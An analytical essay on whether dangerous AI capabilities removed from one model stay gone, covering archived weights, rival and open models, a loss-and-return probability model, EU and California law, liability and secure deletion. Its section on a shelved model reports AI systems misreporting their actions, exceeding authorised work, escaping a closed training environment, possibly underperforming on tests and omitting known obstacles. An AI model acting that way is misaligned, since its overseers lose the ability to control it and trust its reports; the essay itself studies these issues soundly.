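The absence of a dangerous capability in a new model protects people only if older versions, rival companies' models and copies on other people's computers also lack it or are inaccessible.

### What brings a capability back

The quickest way to restore a capability is to run an old model that still has it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a small, low-cost step that would let it offer past models again. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, its concerns include users who value a particular model, limits on research, and the possible welfare of the models. A capability that disappears from the newest Claude model will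 therefore still exist in the company's archive.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, notes that Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights ends if the company does, and suggests that it could arrange for others to take them over. The weights, and any dangerous capabilities in them, would then outlast the company. The promise doesn't cover experimental models that Anthropic neither releases nor uses much. It also covers only weights, but a developer that filtered its training data could also restore a capability by putting the rejected documents back, if it kept them.

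An archived model may not be available to anyone. In January 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first Anthropic model to go through the company's full retirement process. According to The Decoder, Anthropic usually shuts old models down entirely because operating costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of models on offer. It made an exception for Opus 3 because the model was popular, but has not promised to do so for later models.

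Customers can keep an old model in service if enough of them want it. Few will ask for knowledge of dangerous pathogens, but many want help with computer security. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with tighter limits on cyber requests, and conceded that the limits would obstruct some legitimate research into software flaws, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). If the company had instead removed the model's cyber skills, the affected researchers would presumably have asked for them back.

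Customers could also have gone to a rival. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the research organisation Epoch AI found GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about equal on its index of general capability. Models this close overall probably share most of their commercially useful skills, though their strengths can differ. If one company drops such a skill, its customers lose a supplier, but the capability still exists elsewhere. Rivals that lack the skill may be able to acquire it by distilling a model that has it. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2, which should slow this down.

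Models with published weights spread a capability furthest. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. That estimate is for general capability, so the delay for a particular skill may differ, and developers can filter an open model's training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. But if every closed developer dropped a skill and open developers did not, models with that skill would probably be available to download within months of closed models first reaching that level, and nobody could recall the copies. Anyone willing to retrain a published model can also recover a skill that has only been suppressed in it.

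A group with none of these sources can train a new model, and this gets cheaper as training methods improve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The range makes an enormous difference after a few years. Suppose a capability costs $10 million to train today and the price of computation stays the same:

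| Time for the required computation to halve | Cost after three years |
|---|---|
| 5 months | about $70,000 |
| 8 months | about $440,000 |
| 14 months | about $1.7 million |

Later work suggests that small developers benefit less than these figures imply. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), started from an estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their small-scale experiments and survey of other work accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the move to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The transformer's advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computation, so a group with a modest budget would see its costs fall more slowly than a large company would. Better algorithms also don't supply missing facts, so if a capability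 depends on rare documents, the group still has to find them.

### What happened after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer may go without a model only briefly. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. In internal tests, it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the work users had authorised without checking with them.

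These are faults in how the model used its abilities. OpenAI wasn't trying to remove any ability, and according to press reports it was keeping the base model for further training, which would preserve whatever the model had learned in pre-training.

OpenAI had also just paused training of its most capable models, after one of them got onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. It resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI intends to train these models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards.

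OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, is a safety report for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for complex professional work. Customers who had expected a better Astra in October got one 50 days after OpenAI announced that it had shelved the previous version.

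The new model's dangerous capabilities did not obviously shrink. In OpenAI's own test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter and much cheaper model, did so in 50.5%. But by Mowshowitz's reading, outside tests by the security firm Irregular showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, and none of the models solved its 15 hardest challenges. All these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show whether the shelved model had a skill its replacement lacks.

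The biology results are poor evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra lost a capability, because the testers disagree. It scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on the tests OpenAI uses for its "High" level of biological risk. But one outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, and another, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and did worse than it could have. OpenAI did report more signs that this model can tell when somebody is evaluating it, but that doesn't establish that it held back.

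GPT-6.2 Astra behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. This resembles the complaint that GPT-6.1 Astra, the shelved model, misreported its actions. The resemblance doesn't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra inherited the fault, because it is unclear whether it descends from GPT-6.1 Astra, and similar training could have produced the same fault twice.

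OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. The cause, though, is GPT-6.2's tighter default limits, which OpenAI planned to relax for a small group it approves separately.

The episode is weak evidence about whether a removal can last, because nobody attempted one. But it shows that a leading developer can cancel a release for safety reasons while keeping the capabilities behind it.

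### A model of loss and return

The earlier calculation for self-improving systems allowed a lost capability to return with a fixed chance at each update. The same idea works for developers. Suppose that in each generation of models, a developer that has a capability loses it with probability $d$, and one that lacks it regains it with probability $r$. If $p_t$ is the chance that the developer has the capability in generation $t$, then

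$$p_{t+1} = (1-d)\,p_t + r\,(1-p_t).$$

In the long run losses and returns balance, so that $d\,p = r\,(1-p)$, which gives

$$p = \frac{r}{d+r}.$$

With $d = 0.05$ and $r = 0.20$, the developer has the capability 80% of the time. It keeps the capability for an average of $1/d = 20$ generations, then goes without it for an average of $1/r = 5$. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half months after GPT-6 Astra. If each such release counts as a generation, the average absence would last about a year.

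If each of four developers independently lacks the capability with probability 0.2, all four lack it with probability $0.2^4$, or 0.16%. Such a gap begins about once in a thousand generations and lasts 1.7 generations on average, because it ends as soon as any developer regains the capability.

| Assumption | $d$ | $r$ | One developer has it (%) | All four lack it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.05 | 0.20 | 80 | 0.16 |
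| Developers drop it more often | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50 | 6 |
| It seldom returns | 0.05 | 0.02 | 29 | 26 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.02 | 9 | 68 |
| Strict ratchet | 0 | 0.20 | 100 | 0 |

In the strict ratchet, $d = 0$, so a developer never loses a capability it has. The weak version requires only that $d$ is small, but even small losses compound if $r$ is zero. If $d$ is 0.05 and $r$ is 0.5, however, the capability is present 91% of the time even though developers lose it regularly. Whether a capability persists depends on the ratio of the two rates, and the ratchet argument covers only one of them.

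The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either rate for any dangerous capability. The assumption of independence is also doubtful for two reasons, both of which make a general loss more likely.

First, developers may drop a capability together because of a shared rule or norm. If each still lacks it 20% of the time, but half of that time is due to a rule that all four obey, the chance that all lack it at once rises from 0.16% to about 10%. If the rule accounts for all of that time, the chance is 20%. The chance rises because the developers' absences overlap more, even though each is as likely to lack the capability as before.

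Second, developers learn from each other by hiring each other's engineers, reading each other's papers and possibly training on text from rivals' models. A capability should therefore return more slowly once no developer has it. If $r$ falls from 0.20 to 0.05 when all four developers lack the capability, it stays absent from all of them for an average of 5.4 generations instead of 1.7.

Published weights have the opposite effect, and a much stronger one. If working copies are on thousands of private computers, the chance that the world loses the capability is practically zero, whatever the four developers do. The strict ratchet is then very nearly true of the world, even though it is false of each developer. But the capability persists because nobody can find every copy, not because of the selection that Lin and colleagues describe.

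The number of developers that have a capability also matters, not only the chance that none of them has it. On average, 3.2 of the four developers have it at any time in the first row of the table, compared with 1.1 in the third. With fewer developers having it, a thief would have fewer places to steal it from, and a regulator would have fewer companies to watch.

### What the law requires

Removing a capability from one model raises $d$ for one generation. The loss lasts only if something keeps $r$ low through each later pre-training run.

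The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general duty. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", a category that covers help with chemical and biological weapons. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. A recall takes a model off the market, but it doesn't oblige the company to delete the weights or leave the capability out of the next model, and it can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

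The Act lets companies choose their method. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help them comply. The code's examples of suitable measures include filtering the training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting who has access. A company can therefore follow the code without removing any capability from its models. Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, declined to sign the code.

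California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that committed in its framework to filtering pathogen data from every pre-training run would be legally bound to do so. But it could later drop that commitment, as long as it published the revised framework and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

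The framework must also explain how the company protects the weights of unreleased models from theft. Such protection could keep a capability from spreading beyond the company, but it doesn't remove the capability.

These provisions call for developers to manage a risk, but none requires them to remove a capability or to keep a removed one out of later models. Restricting access will usually be a cheaper way to manage the risk than removing the capability.

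### Liability

A company that had to pay for the harm its models helped to cause would have a reason to leave out capabilities that earn it little. Liability lowers $s$, the net advantage of keeping a capability in the general condition from biology. Suppose a model's knowledge of dangerous pathogens earns a company $1 million a year, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody uses it to cause $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, so a company that expected to pay in full would drop the capability.

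In practice, a company would not expect to pay for all the damage from an attack that used its model. The damage could exceed everything the company owns, and a court would have to trace the attack to the model. The criminal who carried out the attack would also bear at least some of the blame.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive removes part of this difficulty. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and allows injured people to claim for defects without proving negligence. A third party's contribution to the harm doesn't by itself reduce the manufacturer's liability. But the directive applies only to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and a claimant would still have to persuade a court that a model's hazardous knowledge is a defect. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. In 2025 the Commission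 dropped its proposal for a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to show that an AI system had caused the harm.

Liability also encourages companies to act safely, by whatever means. A company that guards a capability well may face little more risk than one that removes it, unless someone steals the model's weights.

### Filtering standards and secure deletion

An agreed standard for filtering training data would make a capability more likely to stay absent, because developers would apply the filter by default in each new pre-training run. No binding standard exists. It would have to specify which subjects to remove, how much of the material on them the filter must catch, and how outsiders could verify that a developer had used it. Verification is difficult while companies keep their training data secret. An inspector could instead train a copy of the finished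 model on a little of the missing material and measure how fast it learns, but the developer would have to give the inspector access to the weights.

The proposed controls on certain infectious-disease data, mentioned earlier, could lower $r$ even for developers that have never agreed to a standard, by making the data hard for anyone to obtain. This is probably their main advantage over rules that bind developers one by one.

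Deleting old weights would remove the easiest way to restore a lost capability, and the technique is well understood. A company can store weights only in encrypted form and then destroy the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once. The American standards institute NIST covers this method in its guidance on wiping storage media, which it revised in 2025. It is harder to prove that no unencrypted copy survives on a backup disk, on a customer's server or with a former employee.

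There is a legal precedent for ordering the deletion of models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete the face-recognition models it had built with its users' pictures. The Commission objected to how the company had obtained and used the pictures, not to any danger in what the models could do. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law requires developers to delete a model because of its capabilities.

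Anthropic's promise to preserve its models makes deletion even less likely. The promise has no exception for a released model that later turns out to be dangerous, although a court order would presumably override it. Keeping such a model is sensible because researchers may want to study how it went wrong, and because a sister model with the capability is the best comparison for one without it. But the archive also holds every capability that the company's later models have lost, so its safety depends entirely on security.

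### The competitive objection

A natural objection is that competition will reverse these losses. If one company leaves out a capability, its customers will move to a company that offers it, and the first will either restore the capability or lose influence over how the technology develops. On this view $r$ is high for any useful capability, and the market maintains the ratchet even if individual neural networks can lose capabilities.

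Competitive pressure makes developers reluctant to sell a model with gaps in its capabilities. Bloomberg notes that GPT-6.2 Astra came out only days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and OpenAI priced the new model 20% below GPT-6 Astra for developers.

But the objection depends on each missing capability losing the company customers. A developer would lose little by removing knowledge of dangerous pathogens, because filtering is cheap and few paying customers would notice the gap. The objection is much stronger for cyber skills, because they depend on the programming skill that developers sell.

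Companies also accept some commercial losses for safety. OpenAI gave up an October release, stopped training for 11 days and made GPT-6.2 less useful for permitted security work. These sacrifices are modest, and OpenAI could reverse all of them.

A rule that applies to every competitor removes much of the disadvantage, because no company loses customers to another for obeying it. But developers outside the rule make it less likely that everyone lacks the capability. In the third row of the table, where the capability seldom returns, all four developers lack it 26% of the time. If a fifth developer ignores the rule and keeps the original rates, the chance that all five lack it falls to about 5%. If the fifth has already published weights that include the capability, the chance is zero.

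If open models follow closed ones by about four months, a regulator who first sees a dangerous capability in a closed model has roughly that long to agree on a rule and apply it to open developers. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force.
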